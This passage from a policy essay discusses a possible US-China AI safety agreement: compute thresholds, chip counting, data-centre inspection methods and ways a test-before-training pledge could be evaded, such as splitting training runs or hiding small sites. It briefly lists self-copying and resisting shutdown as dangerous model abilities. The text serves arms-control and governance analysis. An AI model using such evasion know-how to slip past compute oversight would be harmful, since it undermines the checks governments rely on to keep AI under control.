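Sheehan rejects bargaining of this kind, at least over chips. He thinks China would do safety work poorly if it saw the work as a concession, and that Washington should walk away if Beijing offers it in exchange for looser export controls. He has a point about research, which people tend to do badly when they are pressured into it. His argument applies less to limits that inspectors can measure. If China doesn't export a missile to Pakistan, that missile doesn't threaten Pakistan's neighbours, whatever China's motive for keeping it.

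Chinese analysts may draw a different lesson from the Cold War. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation in Beijing in which an American mentioned how Washington and Moscow had slowly built nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the Chinese counterpart replied. One remark is not a national position, but it suggests that Americans who cite this precedent as an obvious success may not persuade their Chinese counterparts.

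People in both countries worry about definitions. AsiaOne reports that Jiang Tianjiao, the Fudan scholar, wants a shared meaning for "meaningful human control" so that the two governments can't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. A post by China's state television asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. It also demanded that Washington first show, with third-party audits, that its rules bind American companies. The Center for American Progress would accept the distinction as a starting point, since a narrow definition could broaden later. The weapons talks show the risk of this approach, because China's narrow definition there has not broadened.

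### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

Proposals for verification usually begin with computing power, because training an advanced model takes many chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement can set a threshold in total operations, known as FLOP, or in operations per second. Inspectors must then account for all the computing power above the threshold that a country could use to break the rules.

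Suppose a data centre has 200,000 chips, each chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. If the threshold is 10²⁷ operations, the centre could cross it in about 72 days. An inspector who knows the number and type of chips can therefore work out how long the owner would need to cross the threshold, even without seeing any software.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, since they might be training a new model or serving the customers of an old one. Researchers are working on several partial answers:

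- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that inspectors could visit data centres with existing technology, but that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.
- *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking where a chip is by timing its replies to trusted servers. It sees export controls as a chance to test tools for later AI agreements, although chips that China makes itself would need a separate arrangement.
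- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that neither country has to trust the other's processors.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often stand in for technology that isn't ready. Access is a political problem as much as a technical one. Soviet leaders long refused inspections on their territory, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spying instead. It also says that an inspection agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, the country Washington says it is racing.

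None of these methods measures whether a model is dangerous. Inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could tell missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts everywhere would accept.

The most relevant proposal for the United States and China is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has both Chinese and Western authors. They ask how governments can turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". "This building contains 200,000 chips" is a checkable claim, but "AI always remains under human control" is not. They discuss checking such claims through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and say that these methods vary in maturity.

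### A pledge to test before training

Xi and an American president could announce a pledge that sounds firm, such as "Neither country will train an AI model above the danger threshold without safety tests." Either government could still comply with its wording while defeating its purpose.

**The threshold could be too narrow.** If a model counts as dangerous only when it can do all four of hacking, helping make a biological weapon, copying itself and resisting being switched off, hardly any model will qualify. China's proposed weapons ban has this weakness. An AI safety agreement should say that any one of these abilities is enough.

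If the threshold were 10²⁷ operations, a company could avoid it by training a model in three stages of 4 × 10²⁶ operations and claiming that each was a separate project. This would resemble China's argument that its M-11 missile fell below the limits for export controls. The pledge should therefore count all the computing that went into a model, including earlier models it builds on.

The tests could come too late or reveal too little, and even good ones may miss something. Developers can't test a finished model before training it, so a workable pledge would require them to pause when training reaches the threshold, test what exists, and test again each time the total doubles. The parties would also have to list the tests. Otherwise a Chinese company could submit its test for forbidden political content, and an American company could submit whatever test it had designed for itself.

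A promise that "neither country" will do the training might cover only the governments, just as the 2015 pledge covered only theft that a government knowingly supported. Someone else could then do the training, so the text should include companies, military and intelligence laboratories, contractors and data centres abroad.

The two governments could declare their large data centres, let inspectors count the chips and allow visits at short notice. A country might still hide a small site, or use a new method that needs less computing, without being noticed. The threshold would therefore have to fall over time. If lowering it took a fresh agreement, either side could block the change, as any party can in Geneva. It would be better to lower it automatically every year unless both governments agreed to stop.

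A breach might go unpunished, so each government could name a limited penalty in advance, such as suspending certain technology licences, and lift it once the other complied. It should keep the penalty separate from disputes over tariffs or Taiwan. Writing the pledge into domestic rules, as China eventually did with missile exports, would also help it survive a change of president.

A better version might read:

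> Neither government will train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ operations, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so, unless independent evaluators test the model at that point and after every doubling. The count includes the operations used to train all earlier models on which the model builds. If the model shows any of the listed dangerous abilities, training stops until the evaluators confirm that the agreed safeguards work. Each government will declare its large data centres and admit inspectors within seven days of a request.

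Both governments should publish it in the same words, which they did in 2015 but not after the Shenzhen meeting.

Neither government is likely to accept this version soon. American inspectors would have to enter Chinese data centres, and Chinese inspectors would have to enter American ones, where they might learn things that Washington has spent years trying to keep from them. The evaluators would need access to models that companies regard as their most valuable secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could also serve as a guide for evaders. The two governments could begin with less, for example by exchanging lists of their largest data centres and letting each other check a few of them from outside.
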